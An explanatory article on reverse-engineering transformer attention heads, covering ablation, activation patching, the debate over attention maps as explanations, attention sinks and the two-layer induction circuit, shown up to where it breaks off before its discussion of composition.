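# Induction heads, activation patching and attention analysis: three tools for reverse-engineering transformers

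## How attention heads work, and three ways to study them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Given some text, it produces a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. People design the training procedure, which gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. The rules that the trained network follows are encoded in the weights rather than written by a person.

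Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those rules by looking inside the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Reverse-engineering a network in this sense means finding the parts that produce some behaviour, saying what each part computes, and checking that account against the network itself.

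The main motive for reverse-engineering transformers is safety. Tests of behaviour cover only the inputs someone thought to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They are also a poor guide to aims that never show in the model's output. The survey also notes that mechanistic explanations take a lot of researchers' time and are often incomplete, and that a correct explanation of a behaviour does not automatically give anyone control over it.

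Much of the early progress was on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Elhage and colleagues made progress on these sooner than on the MLP layers, the other main component, so they concentrated on the heads, even though MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A competent model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. "Colosseum" might be several tokens in a real vocabulary, but this example treats each word as one token, so the prompt has four positions.

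For each token the model looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The list runs to hundreds of numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. This vector, the token's embedding, is the starting state of the *residual stream* at that position. The stream then passes through the layers one after another (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds its result. After $\ell$ layers the stream at a position is therefore a plain sum:

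$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to much later layers, unless a layer in between cancels it by adding the opposite.

Every layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each carrying information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP layer processes each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings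 of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains a common interpretation of the MLP layer as a memory lookup, in which the first multiplication detects patterns in the stream and the second adds the content that goes with each pattern. In the example, an MLP layer might add facts about the building at the position of "Colosseum", and an attention head might then carry the city's name to the position of "in".

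After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect them.

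Layer normalisation complicates this by rescaling the stream each time a layer reads it. Most of this step is a fixed linear operation that researchers can absorb into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single scaling factor that varies with the input. Formulas usually omit this factor, including those below, which makes them somewhat less exact.

### One head in two formulas

A head has four weight matrices: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Let $i$ be the current position and $j$ any position up to and including it. The head multiplies the stream at $i$ by $W_Q$ to get a *query*, and the stream at each $j$ by $W_K$ to get a *key*. Both are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The dot product of query and key (multiply entry by entry, then add up) measures how well the two match. Dividing by the square root of the vectors' length, $\sqrt{d}$, keeps the scores in a workable range, and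 softmax converts them into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$, which add up to one for each current position $i$, form the head's *attention pattern*. The sum stops at $i$ because the model has to predict the next token, and a head that could attend to later tokens could copy the answer.

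Suppose that at "in" some head gives the four positions the following scores. The numbers are invented.

| Position | Score $s$ | $e^{s}$ | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Colosseum | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |
| is | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| in | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 24.80 | 1.00 |

If "Colosseum" scores two points higher than "is", softmax gives it more than seven times the weight. Because softmax exaggerates differences, a head with one clear match puts nearly all its weight on that token. The weights must add up to one even when nothing matches, so heads often have a default token, commonly the first, that receives the weight in those cases.

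The second formula gives what the head adds to the stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The head multiplies the stream at each position by $W_V$ to get a *value*, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the result by $W_O$ to bring it back to the full width of the stream. In the table, the value at "Colosseum" gets 81% of the weight in this average. The model then adds the head's output to the stream, along with the outputs of all the other heads. One can study each head separately because adding their outputs is arithmetically the same as the single larger matrix multiplication that textbooks usually describe for a layer.

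Some newer models, including Meta's Llama 3, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Each head still has its own queries and output matrix, so both formulas apply.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

The first formula uses only $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the second adds only $W_V$ and $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues call these two halves of a head the *QK circuit*, which determines where the head attends, and the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere.

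"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify studying the two halves of a head separately. Suppose we run the model once and record every head's attention pattern, then run it again but force each head to use its recorded pattern, whatever its queries and keys would now produce. Each weight $A_{ij}$ is now a fixed number, so the head is linear. Doubling its input doubles its output, and if the input is a sum of several pieces, the output is the sum of what each piece would have produced alone. All the nonlinearity of a head is therefore in the choice of where to attend. In a model that has attention layers but no MLP layers, freezing the patterns also makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens.

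In a one-layer model without MLPs, each circuit can be written as a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score for each pair of current token and earlier token, ignoring position. The OV table gives the effect of each earlier token on the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read, but searching for the largest ones reveals recognisable patterns.

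The split also causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues found frequently in their one-layer models by reading these tables. For example, a single head may help complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to "keep". Its OV circuit raises "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", and this effect doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The two formulas explain these errors, which would be puzzling from the outside.

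In deeper layers, the tables are no longer enough. The vector at the position of "is" no longer represents only that word, because earlier heads may have written information about the Colosseum there. A later head's queries, keys and values may all depend on that information. The two formulas still hold, but $x_j$ now includes the outputs of earlier components.

### From a head's output to the answer

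The final stream is a sum, and multiplying it by $W_U$ gives the logits, so each component adds its own contribution to every logit. *Direct logit attribution* measures these contributions. For example, the dot product of the vector a head wrote at the last position and the unembedding vector for "Rome" is the amount by which the head raised or lowered the logit for "Rome".

Researchers usually apply it to a *logit difference*, the logit of one candidate token minus that of another, here "Rome" minus "Paris". Suppose the OV circuit of the head in the table would add 2.0 to this difference if the head attended only to "Colosseum", and suppose the other three positions contribute nothing. The head's attention weight on "Colosseum" is 0.81, so it adds 0.81 × 2.0 = 1.62. This multiplies the ratio of the probability of "Rome" to that of "Paris" by $e^{1.62}$, or about 5.

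Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for preferring the logit difference to a plain probability. It cancels out whatever raises both answers equally, such as a component that merely favours the names of cities. It also suits the way the model is built, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whereas its effect on a probability depends on everything else. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. One weakness is that the difference between "Rome" and "Paris" also grows when the score for "Paris" falls, so it is worth looking at the two logits separately.

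Direct logit attribution can show when attention heads contribute little directly to a model's output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to small two-layer transformers that predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a whole number that describes how the curve's rational solutions are organised. Across 50 such models, the second MLP layer contributed 7.5 times as much as an individual attention head on average, and all the heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits. Studying only the attention patterns in these models would therefore miss most of the final step.

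However, the method counts only a component's direct effect on the output. A head that writes information to the residual stream for a later head to use may score near zero even if it is essential.

### Removing a component

Researchers can detect a head's indirect effects by removing the head and running the model again, which is called *ablation*. In *zero ablation*, they replace the head's output with zeros. If the logit difference falls sharply, the model depended on the head for that prompt, whether the head affected the output directly or through other heads.

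Replacing a head's output with zero can overstate the head's importance, though. A head may write roughly the same vector on every input, and later layers may have come to depend on that constant amount. Removing it gives those layers inputs that never occurred in training, so the damage reflects more than the loss of the head's information about the particular sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy and suspected this was the reason. They were studying GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads.

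They used *mean ablation*, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Averaging removes what varies across the prompts and keeps what they share. If a head outputs the name needed in each sentence, and that name is different in every reference sentence, the average still indicates that a name belongs there, but not which one. The result therefore depends on the reference set. If all its sentences mention Rome, the average keeps Rome as well, and a head that supplies the city may look useless.

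Even replacing a head's output with its average can pass misleading information to later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information, from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later components false information. Only deletion measures what the head contributed, but ablation experiments generally mix the two.

With ablation one can also test a set of components together. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives, or ablate the circuit itself and see how much breaks. (The terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" use the same word more loosely, for parts of a single head.)

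If ablating a circuit breaks a behaviour, the model needs those components, but they may not do anything particular to that behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automated methods to extract circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components, counting attention heads and whole MLP layers. For most tasks, ablating the circuit hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. But ablating a different task's circuit did nearly as much harm, with a gap in accuracy of 0.7 percentage points for one extraction method and 5.4 for the other. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which the models apparently need for almost anything. Zero ablation and mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

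### Three tools

*Attention pattern analysis* means reading the weights $A_{ij}$ directly. It takes little compute, since one run of GPT-2 small on one sentence yields the patterns of all 144 heads, and a pattern often suggests what a head might be doing. The method is observational, so a weight of 0.81 on "Colosseum" shows where the head attended, but not what information it took or whether the answer depended on it. A large weight on a token the head attends to by default may move almost no information, because the value vector there is small, so Elhage and colleagues prefer to display each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) treats patterns as a good source of hypotheses that still need a causal test. In 2019, researchers disputed how much more than that patterns can offer.

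*Activation patching* is a controlled experiment. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an internal state such as one head's output, inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts share their language, grammar and kind of question, so any movement comes from the landmark, whereas ablating the same head would disrupt everything it does. Heimersheim and Nanda note that changing the second prompt changes what the experiment tests. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would test where the model represents the language of the text. The result holds for the chosen prompts but may not hold for others. It can also contradict the attention patterns. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, where the input positions stand for prime numbers, patching in the first layer identified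 31, 13 and 19 as the most influential primes, but these were not the primes that received the most attention.

The *induction head* is a known mechanism that researchers can look for in a new model. It continues repeated sequences. In a text of the form A B C A B, the head at the second B attends to the C that followed the first B and raises the probability of another C. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that has marked each position with the token before it. A convenient test is to repeat a sequence of random tokens, so that knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help. Elhage and colleagues ran this test on their two-layer model, and the heads still attended to the right places. When a head matches this pattern, researchers know what it computes on repeated text and can use an explanation that others have already worked out in detail. They need separate evidence to determine its purpose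 in ordinary sentences. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output helps the model avoid repeating a name.

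## Attention maps as explanations: the dispute of 2019 and what followed

An attention map shades each word of a text by the attention weight it received. By 2019, many researchers were presenting these maps as explanations of what a language model had done. That year, researchers published both strong evidence that the maps contain real information and strong criticism of using them as explanations.

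### Heads that track grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018. Google trained BERT to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one, so its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

For each head and each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction, then compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* text. The baseline was a rule that always picks the word at some fixed distance, such as two places to the left. One head in layer 8 attended from a direct object to its verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed distance. Another head in that layer linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the baseline. A head in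 layer 5 linked mentions of the same person or thing, and picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Matching the main word of each mention scored 52%, and a simple rule-based system scored 69%.

The results were uneven. For noun compounds, the best head barely beat the fixed-distance baseline (70.4% against 70.2%). No single head did well across all relations, and the best reached 34.5%. A small classifier that combined the weights of all heads with information about the words reached 77%. The heads' specialisation is striking because BERT was not trained on grammatical labels. But the figures don't show whether BERT uses the information from these heads when it fills in a word.

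### Two tests of attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether the words with high attention weights are responsible for a model's output. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word, updating a state at each step. Their networks read the text in both directions, so the state at each word could depend on the whole text. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turned the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge notes, answering questions about a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

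If attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. "Attention is not Explanation" tested this with two such measures. Gradients measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average agreement between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews. On the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

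They also reasoned that different weights should produce a different prediction. They kept the network's states fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, which often changed the output very little. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one scathing review, the network had put much of its weight on "waste", from "what a waste of time". The search found weights concentrated on "was" instead, but the output was 0.01, clearly negative, with both sets of weights, so the two maps would attribute the same prediction to different words.

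Such alternative weights existed for a large share of the texts. Notes on patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few telling words determine the prediction, and moving attention away from those words did change it. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction can have several good explanations.

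### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. The attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace replaced its weights with numbers that no trained network had produced, chosen separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match one output, which makes its success unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not refute the first.

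Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own experiments on the same kind of recurrent network, first forcing all attention weights to be equal. On news topics, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. A network that does well without learned attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything, so they dropped this task and the one using hockey and baseball posts. On diabetes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

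They also trained the network eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that alone. It varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes, so the extreme alternatives Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less impressive.

For a fairer test, they trained complete networks to match the original's predictions while keeping their attention far from the original's. One such network scored 0.906 on IMDb, as good as the original's 0.902, with clearly different attention weights. They found it harder to produce differences as extreme as those from the text-by-text search without changing the predictions.

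Finally, they used the weights to guide a much simpler network that processes each word without access to its neighbours. If attention marks words that matter, the weights should be useful there too. Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained these F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
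| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every task, the original weights worked better than those the simple network learned. The alternative weights did badly on every task except anemia, an exception Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to skewed data and a handful of highly predictive words. This is good evidence that ordinary training puts attention on informative words.

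Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which match the network's computation. They did not show, or claim to show, that attention maps are faithful. They built networks with different attention weights but the same predictions, and concluded that this should give pause to anyone looking for one true interpretation in the weights.

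### What carries over to transformers

Most of this evidence, and much of what followed, comes from recurrent networks, as the survey *Is Attention Explanation?* by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues shows. In those networks one attention layer feeds the answer almost directly, so its map could explain the whole decision. BERT produces 144 maps for each text, and none of them covers the whole route from the words to the output. Bibal and colleagues distinguish explaining one decision from describing what a model does in general, and they count the grammatical heads as general description. The 2019 criticism applies less to such descriptions, because they do not depend on one map accounting for one answer.

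The problem of alternative weights carries over to transformers. If a head's values are vectors of 64 numbers and the text has 200 tokens, infinitely many sets of 200 weights give exactly the same average, and so the same head output. Bibal and colleagues describe work that splits a transformer's attention into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, use a similar idea to defend processed attention weights, rather than the raw map. They reject the formal arguments that attention weights are irrelevant to explanation, and report that the effective part of the weights has a causal role in predictions that need context.

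### Mixed positions and short values

An attention map labels each position with its word, but by the time a head attends to that position, it may also hold information from other words. Jain and Wallace suspected that this caused the weak correlations they found, and one of their comparisons supports it. When they replaced the recurrent part of the model with a layer that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In a transformer, the mixing begins with the first attention layer, and later heads can use the output of earlier ones, which is called composition.

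The weights also leave out the length of the vectors they multiply, $W_O W_V x_j$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the product:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O W_V\, x_j \rVert$$

Maps that use this quantity, or a close variant such as the one Elhage and colleagues prefer, are *value-weighted patterns*. Here is an invented example for a head at "in", with a marker at the start of the text, as many models require:

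| Position | Attention weight | Length of $W_O W_V x_j$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| The | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Colosseum | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| is | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| in | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

The raw map suggests that the head makes little use of "Colosseum", but after value weighting, that token accounts for 82% of the total and the start marker for 11%.

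BERT's input contains separator tokens that mark where a passage ends, and in layers 6 to 10 these receive more than half of all attention. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens generally contributed little to the output, because the value vectors tended to be shortest where the attention weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors also gave cleaner matches between German and English words in a translation model.

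Length is still an incomplete measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that no later component uses. Finding out what the vector does requires direct logit attribution or an intervention.

### The attention sink

Clark and colleagues suggested that separator tokens received so much attention because many heads attend to them as a way of doing nothing when their function doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to a separator. Gradients supported this explanation, showing that from layer 5 on, changing the attention to separators hardly affected BERT's output.

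An *attention sink* is a token that attracts heavy attention while carrying little information. In models that predict the next token, the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows a clear case in Google's Gemma 7B. One head in the model's first layer attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise.

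The usual explanation for attention sinks is that attention weights must sum to one. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that this constraint forces a sink in a specific task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it meets a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. To output zero while attending to ordinary tokens, it would have to make their values zero, but then it could not output their average at the trigger. It must instead attend to the start token, whose value can safely be zero. In one-layer models, nearly all attention must go there at every non-trigger position. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. A model that replaces softmax with ReLU, which can give every token zero weight, can solve the task without a sink.

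Attention averages information across positions, and over many layers this can make the vectors at different positions too similar. Barbero and colleagues propose that attention sinks, where heads attend mostly to the first token, serve the broader purpose of slowing this mixing. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the start marker. Their account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and both predictions held. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters and 78% in the one with 405 billion. Small models trained on texts of only 128 tokens developed almost no sinks.

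Attention sinks depend on training as well as on the softmax. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, removed almost all of the sink from tiny models by changing only the training objective. This is compatible with Ran-Milo's proof, which applies to a task that requires a head to stay idle most of the time. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites work that distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from those that broadcast information.

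Newer designs give heads another way to switch off. An early proposal, from 2023, adds 1 to the softmax denominator so the attention weights can sum to less than 1. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the residual stream at the current position. Gating cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and improved text prediction. In models of about one million parameters, Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the drop in first-token attention, so the effect may depend on scale.

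Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a gated design in which only 24 of 93 layers use softmax attention over the whole text. The other 69 keep a running state of fixed size and compute no softmax weights, so they have no attention map of the usual kind. Even in layers that have a map, the gate can cancel what a head collects. A weight of 0.9 on an informative word may have no effect if the gate is almost closed, so a value-weighted pattern for such a model must include the gate.

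### Correct answers from unexpected patterns

An attention map may look nothing like the algorithm a researcher expects, even if it has no sinks. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method adds each opening bracket to the top of a stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. The bracket on top determines which closing bracket may come next. A head that followed this method would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

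Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of two bracket types, nested up to four levels deep. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but their attention patterns typically did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied with the random starting point of training. On one test sequence, the attention patterns of two trained models differed by 2.20 or 2.27 on average, depending on whether the models received position information. Random patterns differed by 2.85 on average.

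A proof shows how so many attention patterns can work. If the first layer has marked each bracket with its type and depth, the second layer only needs the contributions of matched brackets to cancel, which leaves information about the unmatched ones for the MLP to decode. Even attention meets this condition, and models that Wen and colleagues forced to attend evenly still reached more than 99% accuracy. The attention map of such a model doesn't show how the brackets nest, because the model processes the nesting in the values and the MLP.

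This is a toy language, and Wen and colleagues do not rule out interpretable patterns in other models. When they fixed the first layer to a particular encoding of type and depth, the differences between training runs dropped to 0.24. They object to inferring an algorithm from a single component, and they say this does not conflict with work that traces whole circuits.

### Reading attention, then masking it

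Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, combined attention maps with interventions to study reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They analyzed 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. To make the maps readable, they averaged the attention weights for each pair of sentences.

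In some heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call *receiver heads*, many later sentences attended to the same few earlier ones. This tendency was fairly stable across problems (a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problem set). The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to favour the same sentences, mostly those that made a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. They gave little attention to sentences that carried out calculations.

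To test whether the favoured sentences mattered, Bogdan and colleagues first used a method that doesn't involve attention. They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from a given sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have more influence on what followed, but the rank correlation was only 0.22.

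They then masked attention to one sentence at a time, blocking all later tokens from attending to it in every head and layer, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. These effects agreed with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 solutions, though again weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Perfect agreement was unlikely because resampling also picks up indirect effects that pass through the sentences in between. Masking, like zero ablation, can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

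The mask blocks every head, so it can test whether later reasoning depends on a sentence, but not whether that dependence runs through the receiver heads. To test the receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues ablated them, and accuracy fell further than when they ablated heads at random.

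## The induction circuit in a two-layer model

An attention map shows where a head attends, but not where the information in its queries and keys came from. Elhage and colleagues traced that information in very small transformers by working directly from the weights. These models have one or two attention layers, typically with 12 heads each, and no MLP layers. Induction heads form in the two-layer models but not in the one-layer ones, so comparing them shows what the second layer adds.

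### What a one-layer model can do

In a one-layer model without MLPs, the logits are a sum of separate paths from the input tokens to the output. One path goes straight from the embedding of the current token to the logits, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path runs through one attention head.

A path through a head involves three tokens: the earlier token that the head attends to, the current token, and the next token whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a *skip-trigram*, because any number of other tokens can lie between the first and the second. In one example from their models, "Israel … K" is followed by "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

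Most heads use their skip-trigrams for copying. When a *copying head* attends to a token, it raises the logit of that same token, and its QK circuit limits this to places where the token could plausibly come next. Some heads can copy a word even when its two occurrences are tokenized differently. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". These heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and raise the logit of "alph". By an eigenvalue measure described below, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Copying is a primitive form of *in-context learning*, the use of earlier text in the prompt to improve predictions without changing the weights.

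The "keep … in bay" error comes from the way a head stores its skip-trigrams. If $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the current one and $c$ the next one, the head's effect on the logit of $c$ is roughly a product of two factors:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

The QK circuit supplies $f_1$ and the OV circuit supplies $f_2$, and neither involves all three tokens. For illustration, suppose the head attends to "keep" with weight 0.6 from "in" and 0.5 from "at", and that at full attention its OV circuit would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay". The head then adds 2.4 to "mind" in "keep … in mind" and 1.5 to "bay" in "keep … at bay", but it also adds 1.8 to "bay" in the wrong phrase "keep … in bay". Using a separate head for each phrase would avoid the error, but *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* points out that a model may have fewer heads than there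 are skip-trigrams sharing an earlier token. The path that bypasses the heads can partly compensate by making "bay" less likely after "in", which it rarely follows.

Skip-trigrams do not completely describe a one-layer model, because tokens compete for a head's attention. *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* demonstrates this with a language of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Any single earlier letter leaves T and F equally likely, so adding up the effects of separate skip-trigrams cannot predict the last letter, but one layer with two heads can predict it. The first head attends to B if B is present, and writes nothing. If B is absent, it attends to C or D, and raises the logit of T for C or F for D. The second head attends to A if A is present, and writes nothing. If A is absent, it also attends to C or D, but raises the logit of F for C or T for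 D.

Chris Olah, a co-author of the original paper, replied that he thinks of this as competition between skip-trigrams, and that the paper was not meant to claim they were independent. The example still matters for reading a model's weights, because the largest entries in the QK and OV tables don't show which tokens will win the competition in a given text.

### Why one layer cannot do induction

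Each letter in the text X Q K X stands for a token (Q and K don't mean queries and keys here). Induction should predict Q next, the token that followed X last time. In the text Q X K X, it should predict K.

Leaving position aside, a first-layer head computes its score for the token Q from the embeddings of Q and the current token X. Both embeddings are the same in the two texts, so the score is the same, as it is for every other token. The head therefore adds the same vector to the final position in both texts and cannot favour Q in one and K in the other. The texts differ in what comes before Q and K, but no head has yet moved that information to their positions.

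Information about position doesn't solve the problem. A head that attends two places back would get X Q K X right and Q X K X wrong, and in ordinary text a repetition can occur at any distance.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a version of this that holds however the model uses position. Each of their texts is a series of token pairs followed by a final question mark. The first token of each pair is 0, except in one pair, where it is a question mark. The second token is 0 or 1. In the three-pair text `0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?`, the correct prediction is 0, the token that followed the earlier question mark.

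At the final question mark, each head takes a weighted average over the text. The second tokens' contribution to this average does not depend on which pair contains the question mark, because a one-layer head scores each token without using its neighbour. The same numbers must therefore give the right answer whichever pair contains the question mark, so they must encode all the second tokens, which takes $k$ bits for $k$ pairs. A layer with $h$ heads, each writing $m$ numbers with $p$ bits of precision, can carry only about $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

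The proof holds whatever the model computes after the attention layer, so adding an MLP there would not help. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector size, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

This is a bound on size. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that results of this kind describe a tradeoff between the number of heads and their dimension and precision. They don't rule out that a given number of heads could succeed if those heads were large enough.

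*1 layer induction heads and some research*, a small informal experiment, shows what a one-layer model may learn instead. The training texts repeated random blocks of 16 to 48 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 256. Two parallel heads learned to spread their attention over positions roughly one block back. This lowered the loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 5.7 to 2.8, which is about as good as guessing among 16 equally likely tokens. The heads had learned to copy tokens without finding the right one to copy, since the score for attending to exactly the right position never rose much above 0.06.

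Induction appeared when the experimenter let the second head read the first head's output. The post still describes this as a one-layer model, which is debatable, but the result supports the same explanation. Induction needs one head to use another head's output, and heads that run in parallel cannot do that.

### Three kinds of composition

A second-layer head reads a residual stream that already contains the outputs of the first-layer heads. Because a head reads the stream through three matrices, composition can take three forms:

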